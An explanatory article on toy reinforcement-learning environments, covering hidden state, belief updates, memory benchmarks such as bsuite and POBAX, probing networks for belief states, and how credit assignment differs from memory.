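# Toy environments for studying how agents adapt: hidden state, delayed consequences, changing conditions, and how far the results transfer

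## What is a toy environment, and what is it for?

A toy environment is a simulated world that researchers keep small so that they can isolate one question about an agent. The agent is a program that observes, acts and receives reward, and it may learn from the result. Its world may be a maze of a dozen squares, a pole on a moving cart, or a pair of levers that give rewards at different rates. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error, have used such worlds since the early 1980s, at first to check that their algorithms worked and later to find out why algorithms fail. In a small world, a researcher can often calculate the best possible behaviour exactly and change one feature while keeping everything else the same. The tasks themselves, such as walking to the middle of a grid, have no practical use, so the results matter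 only to the extent that they hold in other environments.

### The loop and its mathematics

At every step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward, and the next observation. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this loop with an agent that takes action 2 in state 65, earns 7 units and lands in state 15. When it later takes action 2 in state 65 again, it earns 5 units and lands in state 44. The same action in the same state can thus turn out differently by chance, although the probabilities stay the same. The agent learns from the reward only how its chosen action turned out, not which action would have been best.

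The standard formal model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$ that gives the expected immediate reward. "Markov" means that the present state and action settle the probabilities of what comes next, and that earlier history adds nothing. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is its rule for choosing actions. What a good policy maximises, on average, is the return:

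$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with each one multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$ once for every step of delay. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a reward of 1 at the end of a journey. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that arrives after 15 steps has a return of 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps has 0.84, so discounting favours the quicker route. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. The choice of $\gamma$ can also change which action is best. In a small example by Kaelbling and colleagues, three opening moves have returns of 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, so the second move is best, but when $\gamma$ is 0.2 the first move is best.

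The value of a state is the return that an agent can expect on average if it starts there and follows its policy:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ \pi\,]$$

The values under the best possible policy satisfy an equation of their own:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V^*(s') \Big)$$

The value of a state is the reward for the best move plus the discounted value of wherever that move leads. When there are few states and the rules are known, a computer can solve this equation, so the researcher can compare an agent's performance with the best possible.

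All of this assumes that the agent observes the state. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops the assumption. It adds a set of possible observations and a function $O(o \mid s)$, the probability of receiving observation $o$ in state $s$; the agent receives $o$ and never $s$ itself. An ideal observer would then keep a belief state $b$, a probability for each possible state given everything so far, and update it after every action $a$ and new observation $o$:

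$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_s T(s,a,s')\, b(s)$$

The sum uses the old probabilities and the possible effects of the action to calculate how likely each state is after the action. The factor in front then gives more weight to states in which the new observation was likely, and a final rescaling makes the probabilities add up to one. The belief state contains everything in the agent's history that is relevant to choosing the best next action. Murphy calls the exact calculation of beliefs and best policies "wildly intractable" in general. In a world of a few dozen states, at least the belief update is a short sum, which is one reason to keep the world small.

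### One grid, three difficulties

One toy environment is a five-by-five grid. The agent starts each episode (one run from start to finish) on a random square and can move north, south, east or west. The episode ends when it reaches the target, the centre square. In the plain version, the agent observes its coordinates, each move toward the target earns +1, each move away earns −1, and the rules never change. The rewards train the agent, but its policy does not observe them. The problem is so simple that an agent with $\gamma = 0$, which values only the immediate reward, already behaves perfectly.

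Replacing the coordinates with a report of which neighbouring squares are walls introduces hidden state. The eight squares around the centre now look identical, yet they require different moves. An agent without memory that always goes north from an open square reaches the target only if it starts directly below it. An agent with memory can walk into a corner, then count two squares along the wall and two squares in to reach the target. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which an agent going from an office to a printer may be in either of two stretches of hall that look the same but require opposite turns. A memoryless rule that always makes the same move in those stretches takes infinitely many steps on average. The best memoryless rule chooses at random, going east with a probability of about 0.6 and west otherwise, and eventually gets the agent to the printer.

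To study delayed consequences, we can restore the coordinates and remove the step-by-step rewards, so that the agent earns 1 on entering the target and nothing before. The target is four moves from a corner. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shortest route has a return of $0.9^3$, or 0.73, and a route of six moves has a return of 0.59. The agent gets no information about this difference until it reaches the target by chance, and it must then work out which of its earlier moves contributed to the reward. Kaelbling and colleagues call this credit assignment problem the biggest that a reinforcement-learning agent faces. Memory doesn't help the agent choose a move here, because the coordinates already contain everything relevant.

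A third change introduces distribution shift. The researcher restores the step rewards, keeps the coordinates, and after a thousand episodes moves the target to the north-east corner without notice. A previously perfect policy now leads the agent to an ordinary square, with a penalty for each move south or west. The researcher could instead create a different kind of shift by swapping the effects of "north" and "south", or by mirroring the coordinates that the agent receives. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separates the environment (states, actions and transitions) from the task (rewards, starting positions, discount and time limit). In those terms, moving the target changes the task, while swapping the effects of the moves changes the environment.

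### Why an unannounced change is hidden state

Distribution shift and a restricted view are closely related formally, though they look like different problems. If the observation in the last version also included the target's position, the agent would have nothing to relearn. The environment would be one larger MDP with 50 states instead of 25 (each square paired with each of two target positions), and a single fixed policy could be optimal in all of them. Without the target's position in the observation, the agent faces a POMDP whose hidden variable is the current rule.

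Several papers treat changing conditions as a form of hidden state. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes hidden-mode MDPs, in which the world has a small number of modes, each an ordinary MDP with its own best policy, and switches between them by chance. *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020) notes that every such model has an equivalent POMDP. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2021) explains that a task whose parameters vary from one episode to the next is an MDP if the agent can observe the parameters and a POMDP if it cannot.

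We can use the equivalence to work out how quickly an agent should react. Suppose one lever pays out four times in five and another once in five, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that they have just swapped. The agent pulls the lever that used to be good and gets nothing. That outcome is four times as likely if the levers have swapped, so the odds of a swap rise from 1:99 to 4:99, which is still only about 4 per cent. After three failures in a row the probability is 39 per cent, and after four it is 72 per cent (ignoring any further swap in the meantime). The agent should therefore wait for more than one failure before changing levers, but far fewer than ten.

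But the calculation needs a list of the possible rules and a probability for each. The designer of a toy environment can supply both, but in other settings the list may be enormous. *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* raises this objection for worlds with several learning agents, where each agent's changing behaviour is part of the rules that the others face. A POMDP can in principle include a change that nobody foresaw, but there is no reason to expect an agent to hold sensible beliefs about that change if its training never included anything like it.

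### Two ways to adapt, and the agents that use them

An agent can recover from a shift by changing its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, or by using memory while the weights stay fixed. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, set the two side by side. In the first, the agent computes new weights from recent experience $\tau$,

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; \tau),$$

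which means that it takes a small step, of size $\alpha$, in the direction that reduces its error $\mathcal{L}$. In the second, the policy has the form $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t)$, where $C_t$ is a record of what has happened so far, and only this record changes. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers work on the second kind, in which an agent solves a new task with no update to its parameters.

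In the grid, an agent of the first kind overwrites what it learned about the centre, usually over many episodes, and has to learn it again if the target moves back. An agent of the second kind needs past rewards in its record. If it trained on both target positions, a few penalties can be enough to send it to the other one. Its speed comes from that earlier training, and the record can mislead it because it still contains rewards from before the move. Run and Ding propose testing for the second kind of adaptation by giving the policy the same observation with two different histories and checking whether its actions change in the direction that the histories warrant.

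Which route is open depends on how the researcher builds the agent. The simplest learner keeps a table with one entry $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action, its estimate of the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. After each step, the rule known as Q-learning corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \alpha \big( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \big) + (1-\alpha)\, Q(s,a)$$

The large bracket is a newer estimate, made from the reward just received and the best entry for the next state. The rule moves the old entry a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward this estimate. For the plain grid, the table has a hundred numbers, so a researcher can read all of them.

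DQN, short for deep Q-network, replaces the table with a neural network that estimates $Q$ from the observation, so it can handle images and other inputs too numerous to list. It trains the network on a store of past steps. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, adjusts the policy directly, making actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how far each update can move it. The simplest versions of both use a feedforward network, which has no memory and computes an action from the current observation alone. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers from each step to the next, which can store a summary of the past. A transformer keeps a window of past observations, actions and rewards and computes at each step how much weight to give every entry. Researchers can use either of these network designs with DQN or PPO. Kaelbling and colleagues already reported on recurrent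 networks trained to estimate $Q$ values, which seemed to work on simple problems but could settle on poor solutions in harder ones.

### From CartPole to diagnostic worlds

The best-known early toy environment is CartPole, which Barto and colleagues published in 1983. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced upright on it. Mountain Car followed in Andrew Moore's 1990 work. A car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to climb the hill in front of it, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The agent receives a small penalty at each step until the car reaches the top, and the benefit of first moving away from the goal comes only later. Luo and colleagues describe the purpose of the early toy problems as verifying theoretical convergence, which means checking that an algorithm settles on a good policy as the theory predicts. In their standard forms,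 CartPole and Mountain Car give the agent the full state and keep their rules fixed, so they are of little use for studying hidden state or changing conditions.

The T-maze came from animal research. An animal walks up a corridor and turns left or right at the end. If the only clue to the correct turn appears at the start, the animal has to remember it. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) bases a test of memory on the T-maze, for which it cites a 1971 paper by O'Keefe and Dostrovsky.

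In 2013 the Arcade Learning Environment turned dozens of Atari 2600 video games into learning problems, and these games soon drove much of the progress in reinforcement learning with deep neural networks. But as Osband and colleagues observe, doing well at them takes many abilities at once. A poor score may come from weak exploration, weak memory or weak vision, and researchers cannot tell which from the score alone. Small environments that test a single ability, such as Taxi (2000) and RiverSwim (2008), had never quite disappeared. In 2019 Osband and colleagues at DeepMind promoted them again with bsuite, a collection meant to complement the large benchmarks.

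They offered it as a set of "diagnostic experiments" and not as "a leaderboard to climb". A leaderboard ranks agents by score. In a diagnostic experiment, the researcher predicts beforehand that agents with some ability will pass and agents without it will fail, then learns from the pattern of passes and failures. An agent that masters the plain grid and fails only when the coordinates are removed probably lacks usable memory. If it fails the plain grid as well, we can't infer anything about its memory from the second failure. A top score is no achievement in itself, since a programmer could write a perfect policy for the grid in a few lines, and a researcher who tunes an agent until it passes learns little from the result.

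A diagnostic can also be wrong. If the target in the restricted-view grid had always been in the north-east corner, an agent with no memory could have passed by going north until it hit a wall and then going east.

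## How can a task test memory of hidden state?

In a test of memory, the agent can observe a fact and has to act on it later, when its current observation no longer contains it. The designer has to vary the fact at random between episodes, or the agent can learn the answer once and store it in its weights, as in the grid whose target was always in the north-east corner. The designer also has to keep every trace of the fact out of later observations, which is harder than it sounds.

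### Ways of hiding a fact

The simplest way is to show a cue once. POBAX, a collection of environments that Tao, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025), includes a T-maze of this kind. The agent learns at the start whether the reward at the end of a hallway is up or down, and it gets no reminder on the way. (If the agent must first go and look for the cue, the task also tests credit assignment.)

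A designer can also make different places look the same. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a corridor of four squares in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent is equally likely to start on any of those three. Each move goes the intended way nine times in ten and the opposite way otherwise. If the agent moves east and doesn't reach the goal, the probabilities that it is on squares one, two and four are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still doesn't reach the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Although every square it has seen looks the same, the agent is now probably at the far end and should turn back.

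A task can test memory by limiting what the agent sees. In POBAX's mazes, the agent sees only an area three squares by two in front of it, and both its starting point and the goal vary, so it has to work out where it is and remember what it has passed. In the survival game Crafter, Tao and colleagues cropped the inventory out of the picture, so the agent has to remember what it is carrying.

The hidden fact may also be a physical quantity. Zhou's *Structural-Test Geometry as an Inductive Bias for Partially Observable World Models* (2026) uses six tasks, one of which is a version of CartPole with a hidden mass. No single observation shows the mass, but an agent can infer it from how the cart and pole respond to pushes. The agent has to combine evidence from several steps rather than remember a cue.

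### The belief update and the Tiger problem

The belief state is the ideal way to combine such evidence. Each observation shifts its probabilities toward the states in which that observation was likely, and dividing them by their total makes them add up to one again. The Tiger problem, from the same 1998 paper, illustrates this update. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the reward door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and indicates the correct side with a probability of 0.85. Once the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the problem starts again.

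Listening leaves the tiger where it is, so only the observation changes the belief. Suppose that the agent begins with no idea and hears the tiger on the left:

$$b'(\text{left}) = \frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85$$

Opening the right-hand door now would bring an average reward of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$, so the agent should accept the penalty for listening again. A second sound from the left raises the probability to 0.97, and opening the right-hand door then brings 6.7 on average. A sound from the right would cancel the earlier one and return the belief to 0.5. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the optimal policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. The agent needs to store only the current difference between the two counts to follow this policy. If listening is accurate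 only 65 per cent of the time, the required lead grows to five, so noisier observations require more memory.

An agent without memory acts on the latest sound alone, so it loses at least 6.5 on average each time it opens a door. Its best policy is to listen forever, which loses 1 per step. An agent that waits until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than the other listens about 2.7 times before each opening and gains roughly 1.1 per step. Over a long run, then, any agent that averages better than −1 per step must be carrying information from one step to the next.

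### bsuite's "memory length"

Osband and colleagues came close with the bsuite experiment "memory length", which reduces the T-maze to a cue and a choice. An episode lasts $N$ steps, and at step $t$ the agent observes two numbers:

$$o_t = (c_t,\ t/N)$$

The cue $c_1$ is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and $c_t$ is 0 at every later step. The other number is a clock. The agent chooses −1 or +1 at each step, but only the last choice counts. The agent earns +1 if that choice matches the cue and −1 if it doesn't. Earlier choices have no effect, so the agent can't use them to leave itself a reminder in the environment.

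Osband and colleagues ran each agent for 10,000 episodes at exponentially spaced lengths from 1 to 100 and measured its average regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy. The score is the percentage of runs in which this regret is below 75 per cent of that from random choice. An agent that chooses at random earns 0 on average and one with perfect memory earns 1, so a run passes if the average reward exceeds 0.25, which means the agent is right in more than 62.5 per cent of episodes. This threshold is lenient, although the average includes the early episodes, when the agent is still learning.

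Two feedforward agents, DQN and a variant built for exploration, learned nothing at any length above 1. At length 1, the agent sees the cue as it chooses, so the task requires no memory and a failure would have another cause. A recurrent agent trained with A2C, an algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together, did well up to about 30 steps, but its performance fell sharply to close to random at longer lengths.

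Osband and colleagues traced the cutoff to the training procedure. The algorithm trains a recurrent network by working backwards from an error through the network's successive memory updates and adjusting the weights that contributed to the error. For this agent it went back only 30 steps. In a longer episode, the cue falls outside those 30 steps, so no training signal connects storing the cue with the eventual reward. The cutoff therefore comes from this training set-up rather than from a general limit of recurrent networks. If this explanation is right, training through 60 steps should move the cutoff toward 60, unless the longer calculation makes learning unstable.

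A researcher who had tested only $N = 50$ would have seen a plain failure and might well have blamed the network. This is why scalability is among the five qualities that Osband and colleagues look for in an experiment:

- Targeted: performance corresponds to a key issue in reinforcement learning.
- Simple: the task leaves out confounding factors.
- Challenging: it pushes agents beyond the range in which they normally succeed.
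- Scalable: it shows how performance changes with difficulty, not just performance in one environment.
- Fast: it goes from launch to results in under 30 minutes on a standard processor.

The "memory length" task becomes harder as the wait gets longer, while the environment stays simple. Speed matters because a sweep multiplies the number of runs. At August 2019 prices, running the bsuite paper's DQN agent on the whole suite cost less than six dollars.

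### Passing without memory

In richer tasks it is harder to tell what an agent could achieve without memory. In CountRecall, a task in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), the agent watches a stream of 104 cards from four categories and has to report how many cards of a given category have appeared so far. It also sees a timer, so it can tell without memory when half the cards have appeared. If the categories are equally common, an agent that remembers nothing can answer 13 at that point and be right a little under one time in five. An accuracy of 20 per cent there would therefore not be evidence of memory.

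Other leaks come from how the designer generates the tasks. In Dark Key-to-Door, also in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, the agent has to find an invisible key and an invisible door in an eight-by-eight grid. Both stay put for 500 steps while the agent makes repeated attempts, so remembering their positions helps. But if the test rooms had also appeared in training, the network's weights could already contain the layouts, and the agent could retrieve the right one from just a number identifying the room. To prevent this, the policy never receives task identities or hidden layouts, and the 256 test tasks come from a range of identity numbers that the training tasks don't use.

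An agent can also store a cue in its own position. Suppose the corridor of a T-maze is two squares wide and the agent observes its position. A policy without memory can move into the lane that matches the "left" or "right" cue, stay in it, and turn towards that side at the junction. Making the corridor one square wide prevents this, as does moving the agent to a random lane halfway along. Similar shortcuts are harder to spot in worlds with realistic images. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues note that agents in first-person 3D benchmarks such as DeepMind Lab often rely on perceptual shortcuts instead of long-term memory (*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

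A more ordinary loophole is frame stacking, in which researchers give a feedforward agent its last few observations together. This is often done in Atari games, usually with four frames, which reveal the speed and direction of moving objects that a single frame hides. The stack is a short memory built in by the designer, and it lets the agent solve any task whose clue is still in the stack. In "memory length", a stack of four would be enough up to $N = 4$. Tao and colleagues point out that in half of the popular control tasks with masked observations, which hide either positions or velocities, the agent can recover what is missing from only a few earlier steps. Success at those tasks is weak evidence that an agent can remember anything for a hundred steps.

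The basic control for all of these is a memoryless baseline, an agent trained with the same algorithm on the same observations but with a network that has no memory. If this agent does well, the task leaks the hidden information or never needed memory. If the tested agent uses stacked frames, the baselines should include an agent with the same stack and no other memory. Another useful check is to wipe a trained agent's memory just after the cue. If its performance doesn't fall to the baseline, the information must be reaching the agent by some other route.

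A test of memory needs a ceiling as well as a baseline. Tao and colleagues call an environment "memory improvable" if agents with more information about the state outperform agents with less, other things being roughly equal. They illustrate this with Battleship, in which the player fires at a grid to sink ships it can't see. In the hardest version, the agent observes only whether its last shot hit. An agent with "perfect memory" also gets a chart of all earlier hits and misses, and one with full observability sees the ships themselves. Full observability is a poor standard for judging memory, because remembering past shots can't reveal a ship that hasn't been hit. Tao and colleagues therefore used a program to calculate the average performance of an optimal policy based on beliefs, and took that as the ceiling. In their T-maze, the best possible return is $4\gamma^{n+1}$ for a hallway of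 length $n$, so a higher return indicates a bug.

An agent with memory may beat a memoryless baseline for reasons other than memory. In several of the masked control tasks, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents that saw only part of the state outperformed memoryless agents that saw all of it. Remembering the hidden information can't explain this, because the memoryless agents already had it. Something in the recurrent network probably made learning easier. The results also changed with the number of neurons per layer and the number of copies of the environment running in parallel. A fair comparison holds these constant and ideally includes a recurrent agent that sees the full state.

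### Results from recent suites

Tao and colleagues tested three memory agents on POBAX over 30 random seeds: PPO with a recurrent network, the same agent with an extra training term designed for partial observability, and PPO with a transformer. POBAX draws on eight kinds of partial observability, from noisy sensors to unknown opponents, but it includes no environments with opponents and no pure memorisation tests. On the environments in the suite, all three agents did better than the memoryless baseline and worse than the agent with more information. We'd expect this if memory helps and the agents use it imperfectly, but the result also depends partly on selection. Tao and colleagues chose environments and settings in which the gap appears, and they dropped a third maze because none of the agents could handle its exploration problem.

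In most memory tasks, the agent stores a fact and keeps it until the end. Shchendrigin and colleagues tested whether agents can also replace a fact that has gone out of date. Their Endless T-Maze joins many corridors together, each with a new cue that overrides the last. A correct turn earns +1 and a wrong one −1. An agent that keeps following its first cue would always turn correctly in the ordinary T-maze, but only half the time in the later corridors here. In Color-Cubes, a harder task, the agent has to fetch cubes of particular colours while other cubes jump to new positions. In the most difficult version, it sees the new positions without the colours, so it has to infer which cube moved.

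The older recurrent networks performed best. Transformer agents often failed at anything beyond simple retention, and newer designs with structured memories succeeded only under narrow conditions. Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute the difference to the recurrent network's forget gates, which are learned controls that determine how much of the old memory is kept at each step. This is plausible, but the architectures also differ in other ways, so comparing whole agents can't isolate the effect of the gates. The result shows that a good retention score is weak evidence of how well an agent will perform when its world keeps changing.

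### Do networks carry belief states?

These tests all measure behaviour, so an agent could pass by tracking probabilities, as in the Tiger problem, or by following a rule of thumb that happens to work. To tell these two strategies apart, researchers have looked for the belief state inside trained networks.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict the next symbol from hidden Markov processes. Such a process moves by chance among a few hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. There are no actions, so the belief update needs only a matrix $T^{(x)}$ for each symbol $x$, whose entries give the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from one state to another. If the row of numbers $\eta$ is the current belief, the new one is

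$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and the denominator again does the rescaling. For a process with three hidden states, called Mess3, the possible beliefs form an intricate fractal pattern when plotted in a triangle. Shai and colleagues recorded the transformer's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and used linear regression to predict the correct belief from them. The fractal appeared. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression placed every point at the centre, so the pattern was not an artefact of fitting.

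In Mess3, the belief can be calculated from the prediction of the next symbol, so a network that stored only that prediction could appear to store the belief. Shai and colleagues therefore used another process, which emits two random bits and then a bit that depends on whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between the network's representations corresponded closely to distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit) and much less to distances between predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). This suggests that the network had kept distinctions between beliefs that it didn't need to predict the next symbol.

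Recurrent agents that act show something similar. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained networks to estimate $Q$ values. During training, the networks' memory came to share more information with the correct beliefs about variables that matter for control, and less with beliefs about irrelevant ones. An agent trained on reward seems to learn the useful part of the belief state and discard the rest.

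Two studies from 2026 use settings closer to ordinary language models. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary text while steering its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. From one token (a word or part of a word) to the next, the direction usually stayed the same and otherwise moved to a neighbour. A transformer with 110 million parameters then learned from this text alone. A linear regression on its activations identified the current direction 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for an optimal observer with access to the writer's probabilities. The fit to that observer's beliefs was modest, with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random, scored 0.41 on the first model's text. So most of the fit came from recognising the current direction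 from recent words, and only the remaining 0.08 reflects knowledge of how the hidden state moves.

The evidence from larger models is stronger. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. Thirty of the processes were newly designed, so they are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. The weights stayed fixed, and the models had to infer each process from the sequence. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear regression recovered the beliefs with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99.

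These figures overstate the case somewhat. Sequences in which each letter depended on at most the previous one also gave surprisingly high values for most families of processes, so part of the fit comes from structure that has little to do with long memory. For most processes, though, the real sequences did better once the regression target included enough past letters, and by a larger margin where the theory predicted one. Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief encoded in the activations at the last ten positions with a different one, and the model's predictions shifted to match the new belief. Inserting a random belief had no such effect. This is good evidence that the models use the representation rather than merely contain it, at least for predicting the next letter. Whether it affects predictions further ahead remains open. The processes were also ones that the models could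 predict well, and the smallest model often did no better than a rule based on the previous letter alone.

A network can also predict accurately without keeping the fact an agent will need. Zhou trained a world model, a network that predicts what an agent will observe next, in a grid with a hidden goal. The agent sees a cue to the goal, and the model then has to predict the following steps without new observations. Its predictions stayed accurate for 20 steps. Over the same steps, the rate at which a linear readout could recover the goal from the model's memory fell from 95 to 42 per cent, and the error rate in the agent's final choice rose from 5 to 55 per cent. In the processes that Shai and colleagues used, the hidden state soon affects the symbols, so training on prediction rewards tracking it. In Zhou's grid, the cue doesn't affect the observations until much later, so forgetting it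 barely worsens the model's predictions in the meantime. Zhou then added a training term that uses the simulator to measure how differently two histories would turn out, and moves the model's memories of them apart accordingly. With that term, the goal was still recoverable more than 80 per cent of the time after 20 steps.

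## How can learning from delayed consequences be told apart from memory?

Zhou's world model forgot the goal because the cue made little difference to its predictions until many steps later. The effects of actions can be delayed too. Suppose an agent can pick up a key now that it will need for a door a minute later. If it keeps arriving at the door without the key, it may have forgotten where the key was, or it may never have learned that it needs the key to open the door. A better memory would fix the first problem but not necessarily the second. To find out which ability is missing, researchers need tasks that vary the demands on each separately.

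### How a reward travels back along a corridor

Imagine a corridor of ten squares in which the agent always walks east and earns 1 for its tenth step. It observes which square it is on, so it needs no memory. It starts with a value of 0 for every square, and after each step it corrects the value of the square it has just left:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha \big( r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \big)$$

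This is the simplest form of temporal-difference (TD) learning, and Q-learning passes rewards back in the same way. If $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, each correction is complete and there is no discounting. In the first episode, the first nine steps give no reward and lead to squares whose value is still 0, so only the tenth square's value changes, to 1. In the second episode, the ninth square's value rises to 1 because it leads to the tenth. The reward's effect moves back one square per episode and reaches the first square in the tenth episode. With a more typical $\alpha$ of 0.1, the first square's value also starts to change in the tenth episode, but only by one ten-billionth, and it takes nearly a hundred episodes to reach 0.5.

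In Monte Carlo learning, the agent instead waits until the episode ends, then moves the value of every visited square toward the return that followed it. A single episode then provides information about all ten squares, but the information is noisier because a return includes every later reward, even those the action didn't affect. Suppose the first action determines whether the agent gets a reward of 1 at the end, and ten coin flips in between each add +1 or −1. The flips cancel out on average, but in a single episode their sum is typically about 3 away from zero. The agent has to try each option about 80 times for the effect of the first action to be twice the statistical error, and about 800 times if there are a hundred flips.

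One-step updates avoid most of this noise by using a stored estimate in place of the later rewards, but the estimate is wrong until repeated updates have passed the reward back to it. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, describe these problems as variance in Monte Carlo learning and bias in TD learning, and argue that delay makes both worse.

Discounting offers only limited help. It reduces the noise from distant rewards, but it also shrinks the distant reward that matters. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its size and one 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, derive an approximate signal-to-noise ratio for an agent without discounting that adjusts its policy directly and has to learn an early action despite unrelated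 rewards in between:

$$\text{SNR} \approx \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] \rVert^2}{C \cdot \text{Var}\big[\sum_{\text{between}} r_t\big] + \text{Var}_0}$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights that the agent computes from its experience, $C$ is a factor that doesn't depend on the rewards, and $\text{Var}_0$ is the noise that would remain without the unrelated rewards. When the variance of those rewards is large, doubling it halves the ratio, and the agent needs about twice as much experience to compensate.

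### Two lengths

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, define one length for memory and another for credit assignment, so that researchers can work out which of the two a task requires. Let $h_t$ be the history, meaning all observations up to step $t$ and all earlier actions, and let $h_t^{(n)}$ be the part of it that begins with the $n$-th most recent observation. The reward memory length is the smallest $n$ for which

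$$\mathbb{E}[\,r_t \mid h_t^{(n)}, a_t\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,r_t \mid h_t, a_t\,]$$

holds at every step and for every history. In words, the last $n$ observations predict the next reward as well as the whole history does. The transition memory length is the same quantity for predicting the next observation. The larger of the two, $m$, is an upper limit on the memory that an agent needs. If the last $m$ steps are enough to predict every reward and observation, then nothing earlier can improve the choice of action. Ni and colleagues prove that some optimal policy looks back no further than this.

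Credit assignment length looks forward. Let $G_n^\pi(h,a)$ be the expected discounted sum of the next $n$ rewards if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ and then follows policy $\pi$. Let $A^*$ be the set of actions with the highest long-run value. Then

$$c(h;\pi) = \min \{\, n : \exists\, a^* \in A^* \text{ with } G_n^\pi(h,a^*) > G_n^\pi(h,a') \text{ for all } a' \notin A^* \,\}$$

Credit assignment length is the number of steps over which rewards must be added up before a best action has a higher total than every inferior one. Ni and colleagues define a policy's length as the largest such number across the histories it encounters, and a task's length as the smallest policy length among its optimal policies.

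In the five-by-five grid with coordinates and step rewards, the credit assignment length is 1, because a wrong move costs the agent immediately. If the only reward is at the target, the length is 4, since a good first move from a corner doesn't pay off until the fourth step. The memory length is 1 in both cases. Ni and colleagues estimated the lengths for many existing tasks by hand. In this selection, $T$ is the number of steps in an episode:

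| Task | Memory the best policy needs | Upper limit $m$ | Credit assignment length |
|---|---|---|---|
| bsuite's "memory length" | $T$ | $T$ | 1 |
| Repeat First (report the first observation at every step) | 2 | $T$ | 1 |
| bsuite's "umbrella length" (the first choice determines the final reward) | 1 | 1 | $T$ |
| Catch with all rewards paid at the end | 1 | $T$ | $T$ |
| Key-to-Door | short | $T$ | $T$ |
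| Passive T-maze | $T$ | $T$ | 1 |
| Active T-maze | $T$ | $T$ | $T$ |

The upper limit on how much memory an agent needs can be far too high. In Repeat First, the reward always depends on the first observation, but the agent can copy its previous answer. In Key-to-Door, the reward at the door depends on whether the agent picked up the key long before. Predicting that reward takes memory, but choosing the action doesn't, because the agent should try the door either way.

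### Moving the cue by one step

In the passive T-maze, the agent sees the cue at the start and has just enough time to walk to the junction and turn. It loses $1/(T-1)$ for each step that leaves it behind schedule and receives 1 for reaching the correct side at the end. The best policy has a return of 1, and an agent that walks straight to the junction and guesses averages 0.5. Because every wasted step is penalized immediately, the credit assignment length is 1, but the agent has to remember the cue for the whole episode.

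In the active version, the cue is one step to the left of the start. The agent should step left, read the cue and then walk to the junction. The first step brings no reward or penalty, and its benefit appears only at the last step, when the agent knows which way to turn. An agent that skips the cue still averages 0.5. Moving the cue by one square therefore raises the credit assignment length from 1 to $T$ but leaves the memory requirement essentially the same.

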